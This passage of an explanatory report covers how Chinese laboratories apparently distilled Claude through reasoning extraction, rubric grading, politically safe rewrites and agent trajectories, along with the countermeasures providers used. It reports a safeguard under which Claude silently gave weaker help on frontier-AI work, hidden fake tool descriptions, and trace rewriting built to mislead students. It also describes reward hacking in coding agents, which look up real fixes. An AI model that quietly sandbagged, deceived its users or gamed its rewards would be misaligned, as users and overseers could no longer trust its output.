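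Other measures make repeated attempts to extract reasoning harder and more expensive. Anthropic sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has again charged for requests that its most accurate filters block. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

Anthropic's October figures suggest that all this has worked. It reported a cut of around 90 to 99% in harvested data and a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning tokens. These are probably the same measurement stated in two ways, since a tenfold fall is a 90% cut and a hundredfold fall is a 99% cut. The range is wide, since a 90% cut leaves ten times as much extracted reasoning as a 99% cut.

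Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices. If a laboratory found a method that the filters miss, the figures would leave out the reasoning it took, and the safeguards would look more effective than they were. The figures were also early, because Anthropic published them about six weeks after it restricted altering earlier turns, and the laboratories had adapted to its previous measures.

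OpenAI reports an even larger improvement in its own tests. Attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier parts of a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. OpenAI's testers devised those attempts, so a determined laboratory could succeed more often.

### What the safeguards cost other users

The restriction on earlier turns causes trouble for developers who had good reasons to change them. An agent that works for hours, for example, can run out of room for its history, so many developers have their software replace older messages with a short summary. Anthropic thinks this is the most common reason customers need to change their software, and offers its own summarizing feature as a replacement. Inserting reminders partway through a conversation, or adding or removing tools, can cause the same error.

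Developers can choose to have the API discard the affected reasoning instead of returning an error. Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning and may have to redo it. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase output tokens, which customers pay for. People who use Claude through its website or Claude Code don't have to change anything, although switching accounts in the middle of a Claude Code session makes the next reply slower and more expensive.

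The filters also block some benign requests, though Anthropic puts the share below 0.1%, EconoTimes reports. At a rate of 0.1%, a customer that sends 10 million benign requests a month would have 10,000 of them blocked, and may have to pay for those. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of distillers' traffic.

O'Shei raises a different objection, which applies to summaries as well as the newer restrictions. Developers watch an agent's reasoning for early signs that it has misunderstood its instructions. If they can't see the reasoning, they may not find out until the agent deletes the wrong files. A summary gives some warning, but it may leave out the odd remark that would have alerted them. O'Shei accepts that traces are not always reliable, but thinks customers who pay for the reasoning tokens should be able to read them.

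### Safeguards that users cannot see

Distillers can learn from a visible safeguard which requests to stop sending. A hidden one can leave them training on bad data, but it can mislead honest customers in the same way. Anthropic ran into this problem with Fable 5 in June 2026. It disclosed in the 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards, that Claude would be less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models and that users would not be told when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

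This covered requests for help with things like training infrastructure and chip design, so it was not a defence against distillation in the narrow sense. Fable 5's interventions against distillation attempts were visible, according to the same passage. But it had a similar aim, to stop competitors using Claude to build their own models, and researchers would have been unable to tell whether a poor answer was the best Claude could do. Many of them objected, and within days Anthropic gave up the secrecy, so that users would see a notice when Claude refused a request or passed it to a weaker model. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards might be easier to get around and that false alarms could increase while it adjusted its filters, according to WinBuzzer (2026).

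Libon and colleagues recount that leaked source code for Claude Code revealed another hidden measure. Anthropic's API could silently add descriptions of nonexistent tools to a session's instructions. They class this as one of the defences that alter a model's output to make it worse for training.

Trace rewriting would go further. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) have a second model rewrite each trace so that it still makes sense and reaches the right answer but is bad to learn from. To find good instructions for this model, they had another model propose some, trained small test student models on the resulting traces, and used the students' scores to guide the next proposals. The best instructions cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger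 students lost more, perhaps because they learn the flawed reasoning more thoroughly.

The same method can plant a watermark, a harmless association that a student model learns from the traces. If a company later suspects a rival's model, it can test for the association by asking that model a few questions. Ma and colleagues report almost no false alarms. Such a test would be useful in a dispute where outsiders have little evidence to check.

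Libon and colleagues point out that both *DistillGuard* and the trace-rewriting experiments assume an opponent that asks each question once and trains on every answer. Neither therefore shows how well a defence would work against a laboratory that adapts. Even routine filtering, like Alibaba's for Qwen3, is more than this opponent does.

Rewriting also makes the problem with hidden reasoning worse for honest customers. A developer who reads a summary knows that something is missing, but a rewritten trace looks complete. A developer who used one to check an agent's work would be relying on text that the provider had deliberately made a poor guide to solving the task.

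## Grades and politically safe rewrites: DeepSeek's other two requests

Besides asking Claude to write out reasoning, DeepSeek asked it to grade answers against rubrics and to produce politically safe alternatives to sensitive questions. The grades could help train a model on tasks that no program can check, such as giving medical advice. The rewrites would have added little to what DeepSeek's models could already do, but could help the company comply with Chinese content rules.

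### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

A rubric breaks one hard judgement, such as whether medical advice is good, into smaller ones that a grader can answer with yes or no. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate a score like this:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c₁ is 1 if the answer meets the first criterion and 0 if it doesn't, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and k is the number of criteria.

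One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous. The criteria below are theirs, slightly shortened, and the two answers are invented. Answer A has the correct calculation and recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and warns against overcorrection, but shows no calculation.

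| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood readings | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | no | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |
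| Score | | 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer scores almost as well as the safe one. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, so that a harmful dose could outweigh neat arithmetic. This method worked better overall than the weighted sum.

Unlike imitation, grading leaves the writing to the student. DeepSeek's model would learn from its own attempts and take only judgement from Claude.

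### From scores to training

DeepSeek uses a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), most recently for the specialist models behind its V4 series, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. Suppose Claude gives four answers 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6, and the standard deviation is

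√[(2² + 0² + 1² + 1²)/4] = √1.5 ≈ 1.22.

Each answer's advantage is its distance from the mean divided by 1.22, and it determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

| Score | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2 | 1.63 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.82 |

Training makes the tokens of the top answer more likely and those of the bottom two less likely. The answer that scored 6 has no effect. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in the best answer also becomes more likely.

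A grader can be harsh without doing harm, because marks of 5, 3, 2 and 2 would give the same advantages. Inconsistency is a bigger problem. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the grader gives them 7, 7, 7 and 8. The standard deviation is only 0.43, so the last answer gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the clear winner got in the first example. Random errors like this tend to cancel out over many prompts, but a steady preference for long or confident answers doesn't, so the student will learn to write them.

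### Live grading or a stored set of grades

Anthropic said the grading tasks made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". DeepSeek could have sent each new batch of answers to Claude during training and waited for the grades. It could also have collected grades in advance and used them to train its own reward model.

A live run needs a lot of grades. A training step with 512 prompts and eight answers to each takes 4,096 grades. If Claude graded one answer per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover about 37 steps. Only part of the traffic was grading, and if that part was a third, which is a guess, it would cover about 12 steps. Alibaba's reinforcement learning for Qwen3 took 170 steps. In the main experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, one pass through 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each would take 320,000 grades.

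These numbers depend heavily on how many answers DeepSeek put in each exchange. If it put all eight answers to a prompt into one exchange, a step would take only 512 exchanges, and 50,000 exchanges would last 98 steps. That would be enough for a real experiment, so the volume alone doesn't rule out a live run.

Lambert doubted a live training run for a different reason. In Interconnects, he called it "extremely unlikely" because DeepSeek's access was so distributed. In a live run, expensive chips may sit idle until the grades come back, so a slow reseller or a batch of banned accounts could delay the whole run. But distributed access doesn't rule out a live run either. Anthropic thought DeepSeek had spread its requests over many accounts for speed and reliability, which a live run would need. The synchronised traffic Anthropic saw could have come from a training program sending a new batch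 after each step, or from a program working through a stored list.

A stored set of grades still seems more likely, because it suits unreliable access much better. DeepSeek could gather grades at whatever pace the accounts allowed and train its own grader on them. That grader could mark millions of answers on DeepSeek's own chips, and Anthropic couldn't stop it by closing accounts.

Grades can also be used to sort another model's answers. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking challenges from another American laboratory's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. DeepSeek could have used Claude in the same way to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning.

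### What DeepSeek could already do, and what grades could add

DeepSeek already had capable graders. RewardBench tests whether a grader can pick the better of two answers. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 averaged 87.0 on it, about level with the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 89.6 when six of its judgements were combined by majority vote. DeepSeek used V3 with voting to give feedback on V3's own answers to open-ended questions.

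A few months later, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described a smaller grader that DeepSeek had built with Tsinghua University. It was based on Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. For each question, the grader writes its own principles for judging the answers, critiques each answer against them, and gives it a mark from 1 to 10. In training, it received a reward of +1 when it gave the right answer the highest mark and −1 otherwise. The scores below are averages over four sets of test comparisons.

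| Grader | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek's grader, one judgement | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek's grader, 32 judgements added together | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek's grader, best 16 of 32 judgements | 72.8 |

In the last row, another model decides which judgements to keep. This way, DeepSeek could match the Claude of 2024 with a fairly small model, but clearly beating Claude took many judgements per question.

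To train a grader like this one, DeepSeek needs to know which answer in each group is best, and newer Claude models could still supply those verdicts where human ones are scarce. Claude could also write the principles the grader uses. When Liu and colleagues had Gemma judge difficult chat answers, it scored 59.1 without principles, 64.0 with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0 with principles written by GPT-4o. The last score overstates the benefit, because they kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led to the right verdict. On a second test, the same principles raised Gemma's score only from 56.1 to 57.3.

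Gunjal and colleagues tested how rubrics affect the student model. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| How the student learned | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Marks for closeness to a reference answer | 31.7% |
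| Marks against a rubric a model wrote without seeing a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Marks against a rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| Marks against a rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The student gained much more from rubric grading than from copying experts, although 3,500 examples is a small set for imitation. With 16 answers per prompt, one pass through the set requires 56,000 grades, so DeepSeek's traffic could have supported an experiment of this size.

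The grader was GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, so most of the difference between 23.9% and 35.9% came from the rubrics. Rubrics also narrowed the gap between weak and strong graders when the team tested models of different sizes. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote DeepSeek's rubrics. If DeepSeek already had good ones, it may have gained little by having Claude apply them. Claude might have been more useful for writing the rubrics, but a strong model's advantage was modest there too. Without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics produced a student that scored 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

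These gains may be overstated, because GPT-4o mini also graded the tests in the main comparison. A student trained to score well with one grader can be expected to do well when the same grader marks its tests. In that comparison, rubrics beat plain marks by up to 31% on HealthBench in relative terms, but by only 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much the student's ability improved.

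Rubrics can help even where a program can check the final answer, because a correct answer may come from bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, cites an experiment in which combining automatic checks with rubric marks worked better than using either alone.

DeepSeek had adopted rubrics by the time it built V4. It dropped the separate reward model that gives each answer a single number, and V4 itself uses rubrics to grade answers to hard-to-check tasks. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading along with its writing. DeepSeek reports needing only a small, varied set of human annotations for this. Grades from Claude could have served the same purpose, but DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't mention Claude.

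Lambert expected DeepSeek's February traffic to have a negligible effect on V4 because 150,000 samples is very little for model training. He is probably right if the samples are answers for a model to imitate. His argument is less convincing for grades, since a few thousand good ones could improve a grading model that then marks millions of answers.

### What Claude may have rewritten

Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to produce "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, "likely in order to" train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic saw the requests but had to infer their purpose.

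It isn't clear what Claude wrote. An alternative to a query would normally be another query, but a model learns to steer a conversation by training on example answers. If someone asked, "Why is the lawyer Chen in prison?", the possibilities might look like this (all the wording is invented).

| Type of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | I can't discuss this topic. |
| Safe answer | China's legal profession has grown quickly, and lawyers have to pass a demanding national exam. Would you like to know what it covers? |
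| Safe question | How do people become lawyers in China? |

If Claude wrote politically safe answers, DeepSeek could pair each one with the original question and use the pairs for supervised fine-tuning. This would make its model more likely to deflect similar questions. With enough pairs about different people and events, the model would also deflect questions about people who weren't in the data, just as a model trained on worked solutions can solve new problems.

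Flat refusals are easier to produce than deflections, because the same sentence works for every question. But users who get a refusal know they have reached a forbidden subject, while they may not notice a smooth change of subject. Deflection takes more varied examples, because each answer has to stay close enough to the question to sound responsive. A good writer like Claude would be useful for producing those examples.

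The pattern can also spread further than the developer intended. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites a 2025 study that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism as well as politics.

### What Chinese rules require

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) summarises China's Interim Measures for generative AI as requiring conformity with state ideology and prohibiting politically sensitive content. The current technical standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), is numbered GB/T 45654 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Regulators refer to the responsible committee's specifications when they enforce the rules, though the committee isn't a regulator itself.

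The standard requires a developer to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 legitimate ones, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, whose website summarises AI regulations. In tests of 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of the legitimate ones.

A crude filter could easily fail the second test. If 40 of the 300 legitimate questions mentioned a party leader and the model refused all of them, its refusal rate would be at least 13%. A model that answered such questions blandly would pass. Deflection may not help with the questions a model is supposed to refuse, since the testers might not count a change of subject as a refusal. So the standard gives DeepSeek a reason to want deflection mainly for questions near the border between forbidden and allowed.

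It also suggests a use for safe questions. Claude could have turned forbidden questions into similar but harmless ones. DeepSeek could test its models on these, or train the models to answer them while refusing the originals.

### How DeepSeek's models handle sensitive questions

Qiu and colleagues tested R1 for both refusal and deflection. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese censors have removed. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics (1.9%). They measured deflection by whether R1's reasoning used words from the topic while its final answer used none, which happened on another 72 topics (11.1%).

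Counting words is a rough way to detect deflection, because an answer can address a topic in different words. The team also tried 20 topics unrelated to China and found no deflection, but 20 is too few to rule out false positives. A method that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary answers would still have a 36% chance of flagging none in 20.

V3 shows a similar pattern. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors and put them to V3. The model refused only 48, but answered 1,296 with favourable, template-like statements about China that missed the question. V3 came out in December 2024, so DeepSeek had evidently found a way to make a model deflect before most of the period in which US agencies say it was drawing on American models.

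R1 skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals examined for *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). Skipping doesn't seem to cause refusal, because R1 refused only 3 of 100 harmless questions when the researchers forced it to skip. R1 may skip its reasoning when it refuses because DeepSeek trained it on sensitive questions paired with short replies, with no reasoning in between.

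Not every study finds more deflection than refusal. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and DeepSeek refused more often and more directly than the other two. The difference may come from the product tested. A company can add a separate filter to its public chatbot that blocks answers the model itself would have given, and people who download the weights don't get that filter.

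The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead measures how often a model's answers agree with misleading Communist Party claims. In September 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. V3.1's rate on one set of questions was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

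CAISI used a larger set of questions in its next evaluation, so the scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, making it the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese but agreed with only 7% in English. An answer that changes the subject without repeating an official claim would probably score low on this test, so CAISI's figures may miss much of the deflection that Qiu and colleagues were looking for.

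R1-0528 was also more evasive than the original R1. Earlier versions often tried to answer sensitive questions in some depth, while the update used political slogans, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). The timing fits Anthropic's inference, since the change came during the period the US agencies give for DeepSeek's use of American models. The style fits less well, because DeepSeek had little need for Claude to write phrases such as "a community of shared destiny for mankind", and a developer with thousands of varied rewrites from Claude would expect less repetitive answers.

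### Other uses for the rewrites

DeepSeek may have wanted Claude's rewrites because its own models' answers were so formulaic. If so, Anthropic is right about the purpose, and the rewrites were meant to make existing censorship less obvious.

DeepSeek could also have used pairs of sensitive and safe questions to train a filter that blocks only the sensitive ones. Or its researchers may have been cleaning up a collection of prompts. Real users ask many questions about politics, and a Chinese company might prefer to replace those before using the rest for unrelated training. That would require the same kind of request to Claude but wouldn't teach DeepSeek's models to deflect questions.

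If Claude wrote answers, Anthropic's explanation is still the most natural one, because politically safe answers to forbidden questions have few other uses. If Claude wrote questions, it is at least as plausible that DeepSeek wanted them for a filter, a test set or a cleaned collection. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing one example. Tests of later models might also help, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost.

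## Coding, tool use and computer use: what MiniMax and Moonshot asked for

MiniMax and Moonshot sent more than 99% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, and most of the abilities Anthropic listed for them concern agents. Lambert thought agents were sensible to copy. He wrote in Interconnects that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at navigating multi-step work, though he expected rivals to catch up over the following months.

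### What each ability involves

Anthropic did not define the abilities it listed, and several of them overlap. The table gives their usual meanings through invented examples.

| Ability | Example | Listed for |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Write a function that tells whether a date falls on a weekend | Moonshot |
| Agentic coding | Find out why a calendar program skips 29 February, fix it and run the tests | MiniMax |
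| Tool use | Look up an order in a database and issue a refund through the payment system | Both |
| Orchestration | Give ten agents a country each to research, then merge their findings | MiniMax |
| Computer use | Book a train on a website by looking at the screen, clicking and typing | Moonshot |
| Computer vision | Read the values off a photographed chart | Moonshot |
| Data analysis | Work out from two years of sales figures why profits fell | Moonshot |

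Moonshot's list also includes "agentic reasoning", which means deciding what to do next over a long task. It has "coding" where MiniMax's has "agentic coding", but Moonshot probably wanted both kinds, since Anthropic said all three campaigns targeted agentic abilities.

In tool use, the developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format, and other software runs the tool and sends back the result. The model has to pick the right tool, fill in the inputs correctly and notice when a result looks wrong. A coding agent does all this with a search tool, an editor and a test runner, so agentic coding is partly tool use.

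Computer-use agents operate programs through the screen, so they don't need a list of tools for each one. In *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project for training these agents, the model receives a screenshot and responds with a mouse or keyboard action. A trajectory is an instruction followed by alternating screenshots and actions. This works with any program a person can operate, but it is slower than calling tools and more prone to error, since a click a few pixels off may hit the wrong button.

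Vision is only part of computer use. *GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests computer-use agents on locating an element on the screen, working out what the screen contains, and predicting the next action. A model with good vision can do the first two and still choose the wrong button to press. Vision also has many uses besides operating a computer, such as reading a scanned invoice.

Data analysis often involves writing code to reach a finding. A program can check that the code runs, but not whether a finding such as "profits fell because the Leeds shop closed" is the right explanation. The data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published is a request for this kind of finding. Anthropic did not say who sent it, but Moonshot seems the most likely sender, because data analysis appears only on Moonshot's list and the prompt came through "hundreds" of accounts, the number Anthropic gave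 for Moonshot.

### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but charges for delivery when a customer spends exactly £50. An agent's trajectory might look like this invented example:

| Step | What the model does | What comes back | What a student can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides to reproduce the fault before changing anything, and searches the project for "delivery" | Two files, fees and emails | Planning, and choosing a search over reading every file |
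| 2 | Opens the fees file | A line that makes delivery free if the total is more than 50 | Finding the likely cause |
| 3 | Writes and runs a short script that orders £50 of goods | An error: the script can't find the shop's code | Testing a theory before acting on it |
| 4 | Works out that it ran the script from the wrong folder, and runs it from the right one | Delivery: £4.99 | Reading an error and recovering |
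| 5 | Changes "more than 50" to "50 or more" and runs all the tests | 41 pass, one fails | Checking for side effects |
| 6 | Reads the failed test, finds a second copy of the rule in the emails file and changes that too | 42 pass | Recovering from an incomplete fix |
| 7 | Runs the £50 script again, deletes it and reports that the job is finished | Delivery: £0 | Stopping, but only after a check |

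The finished repair changes two lines. A student model trained only on those lines would learn nothing about the habits in steps 3, 4 and 7, which matter in every project, not just the one with this delivery rule.

Each step of a trajectory can become its own training example. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) split a seven-step trajectory into seven examples, each pairing the history so far with the next step. An API exchange already has this form, because the request contains the history and the reply is the next step. A laboratory that saved its exchanges with Claude would therefore have had little to convert.

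Real trajectories are much longer than seven steps. In *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), coding trajectories from two Chinese models averaged 58 to 131 steps, depending on the model and the agent software. The models wrote about 230 to 310 tokens per step. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges all came from trajectories like these, they would make up 99,000 to 224,000 trajectories and contain 3 to 4 billion tokens written by Claude.

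### Imitating good trajectories

A laboratory can fine-tune a student on trajectories in which the teacher's repair passed the project's tests.

The best-known open experiment, *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher. Claude attempted 8,686 bug-fixing tasks, some of them several times, and 36% of its 17,906 attempts passed the tests. The team kept at most three successes per task, because trajectories from tasks that Claude solved repeatedly made student models worse. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the remaining 5,016 successes raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from 6.8% to 40.2%. Claude scored 58.2% with the same agent software, so fine-tuning closed about two-thirds of the gap.

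Claude could take at most 75 steps per attempt, so collecting the experiment's data took no more than 1.34 million requests, about a tenth of MiniMax's count. With a limit of $2 per attempt, the collection cost at most about $36,000.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a larger scale in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. The model made five attempts at each of 25,000 tasks, and 71,498 attempts passed all the tests. The successful attempts came to about 3.5 billion tokens, or 49,000 each. The total of 125,000 attempts is within the range estimated above for MiniMax.

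Ahmad and colleagues at the American chip company Nvidia used MiniMax's M2.5 as one of their teacher models. Its weights are public, so they didn't need false accounts to access it.

| Experiment | Teacher | Trajectories | Student before | Student after | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | 6.8% | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71,498 | 22.0% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
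| Ahmad and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B | 207,489 | 51.6% | 61.7% | 80.2% and 72.0% |

All the scores are for SWE-bench Verified. The students in the last two rows are versions of the same small Qwen3 model, but Ahmad's team started from one that Alibaba had already trained for coding. Their student gained far less from nearly three times as many trajectories. The 64.0% may also be a little high, since Ahmad's team got 59.2% when they tested the same student.

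The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. When Zhao's team ran the same procedure on the tasks from *SWE-smith*, the student reached only 54.6%. The team's own tasks came from 5,200 projects, compared with 128 for *SWE-smith*. Yang and colleagues had also found that students improved when the same number of trajectories came from more projects.

Student models pick up their teacher's working habits, including bad ones. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave Claude the code and output of a failing test instead of a written description of the bug. Claude then tended to skip reproducing the bug. A student trained on those trajectories tried to reproduce it in only 127 of 500 problems, compared with 379 for a student trained on trajectories from ordinary descriptions.

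The 32-billion-parameter student learned when to stop better than it learned how to recover from getting stuck. When it judged that it had finished, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude. But more than a quarter of its trajectories contained a run of at least ten repeated actions, usually opening one part of a file after another, compared with less than 4% of Claude's. Trajectories with such a run failed 89% of the time. This fits the problem of compounding errors, because a training set of successful trajectories has few examples of an agent that is completely stuck.

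It is less clear whether a laboratory has to discard failed attempts. Only 65,244 of Ahmad's trajectories fixed the problem, yet the team's best student trained on all 207,489 and still improved. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), by contrast, fine-tuning on a teacher's failed and successful trajectories together made a student worse. One likely reason is that *SWE-OPD* kept attempts that had run out of steps, while Ahmad's team removed them, as well as attempts that changed the tests or called tools incorrectly. An attempt that ends with a plausible but wrong repair can still show good searching and testing, but one that repeats the same actions until it runs out of steps mostly teaches a student to do the same.

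### Making tasks for the student to practise on

A laboratory can also use a strong model to write problems that the student model then solves by itself. Anthropic said in its February post that laboratories want either good answers to train on or "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for reinforcement learning. To learn debugging through reinforcement learning, the student needs a broken program, a description of the fault and tests that pass only when the fault is gone, but not Claude's solution.

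*SWE-smith* shows how cheaply a team can make these tasks. The team produced 50,137 of them for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work by adding bugs to working projects. For some bugs, a model rewrote a function to include a mistake or undid a past improvement. For others, a simple program deleted a condition or swapped a plus for a minus. The team kept a bug only if it made at least one passing test fail, and a model wrote the sort of complaint a user might file about it.

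Zhao and colleagues began with 6 million changes that programmers had made to public projects, because bugs added deliberately to working programs tend to be simpler than real ones. One agent got each project running, a second wrote tests and a third wrote a description of the problem. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write the descriptions because it gave away the solution less often than the alternatives. Four doctoral students checked 100 of the finished tasks and found 94 sound.

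Models can improve by practising such tasks without a teacher model. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 6,000 examples raised a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The developers had to guard against cheating, since a model that practises thousands of times will find any shortcut that earns the reward. A common shortcut is to look up the real fix in the project's stored history. Zhao's team deletes that history before the agent starts, and Ahmad's team scans every command for attempts to read it.

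Anthropic did not say whether MiniMax or Moonshot used Claude this way, but its September report describes other laboratories that did. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. Xiaomi had it rebuild programmers' working environments from saved conversations, and Alibaba used it to help develop reinforcement learning environments.

An agent that gets a project running and writes tests for it can send the same sort of requests as an agent that fixes bugs. "Agentic coding" on Anthropic's list could therefore mean that MiniMax was collecting bug fixes to imitate, building practice tasks, or both.

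### Learning to use a computer

Training data is harder to collect for computer use than for coding. Programmers leave a public record of their changes, but hardly anyone records every click with a screenshot. An agent that generates the data has to run on a real or simulated desktop, which takes much longer than running tests on code.

In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) generated much of their training data without operating a desktop. Two people first recorded themselves completing 312 Windows tasks in a day. The team gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the screenshots and actions and had it write the thinking that might lie behind each action, much as DeepSeek later had Claude write the reasoning behind finished answers. Claude then proposed nine alternative actions for each step, with reasoning for each. The team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that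 accepts images, on the resulting 27,000 examples.

| What the student learned from | Score on 141 Windows tasks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 14.9% |
| The human recordings, with Claude's reasoning added | 17.2% |
| 3,120 whole trajectories by Claude | 26.2% |
| The human recordings, with Claude's reasoning and alternative moves | 36.0% |
| (Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself) | 32.6% |

The best student beat its teacher by about five tasks, which could be luck. It beat the student trained on Claude's whole trajectories by a wider margin. He and his colleagues think those trajectories suffered because Claude's errors accumulated. The comparison may be unfair, though, because Claude failed about two-thirds of the test tasks and the team doesn't mention removing failed trajectories from the training data. Claude needed about 900 hours to produce the whole trajectories on simulated desktops, but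 only three to suggest moves for the recorded ones.

If Claude gave one suggestion per request, the method took about 27,000 requests, less than 1% of Moonshot's February count. Moonshot could have run many experiments of this size and still had most of its exchanges left for coding and other targets.

The team examined 50 tasks that only the trained student completed and found that Claude's help had mainly improved its planning, including checking its work and correcting itself. The student was not noticeably better at clicking in the right place and gained little knowledge of particular programs. That may be partly because the training left the part of the model that processes images unchanged. A version with 7 billion parameters improved only from 5.0% to 6.4%, probably because it processed images of the screen too poorly for better planning to help.

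The student also sometimes carried on after finishing a task and undid its own work. As a result, it scored 36.0% with a limit of 30 steps but only 31.4% with a limit of 50. More than 90% of the recordings were 15 steps or shorter, so few of them showed how a long task ends.

In a newer study, Jung and colleagues, from Nvidia and the University of Washington, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the teacher. The model invented tasks for simulated desktops, checked that each was possible and carried it out. For example, before it kept a task about a quarterly report, it checked that the report was on the desktop. This produced 93,000 trajectories, which yielded 3.1 million training examples. Fine-tuning on them raised the score of UI-TARS, a small open-weight model for computer use, from 26.3% to 45.0% on OSWorld, a test with 369 desktop tasks.

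When the team instead fine-tuned the same model on AgentNet, a public set of 22,500 human trajectories, its score fell to between 8% and 10%. The team blames the drop on AgentNet's short, simple tasks and careless recordings. Some of the simulated desktops came from files supplied with OSWorld, which may have given the model trained on K2.5's trajectories an advantage on that test. Still, a drop that large suggests why a laboratory might prefer a strong model's trajectories to those of hired workers.

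### What MiniMax says about its own training

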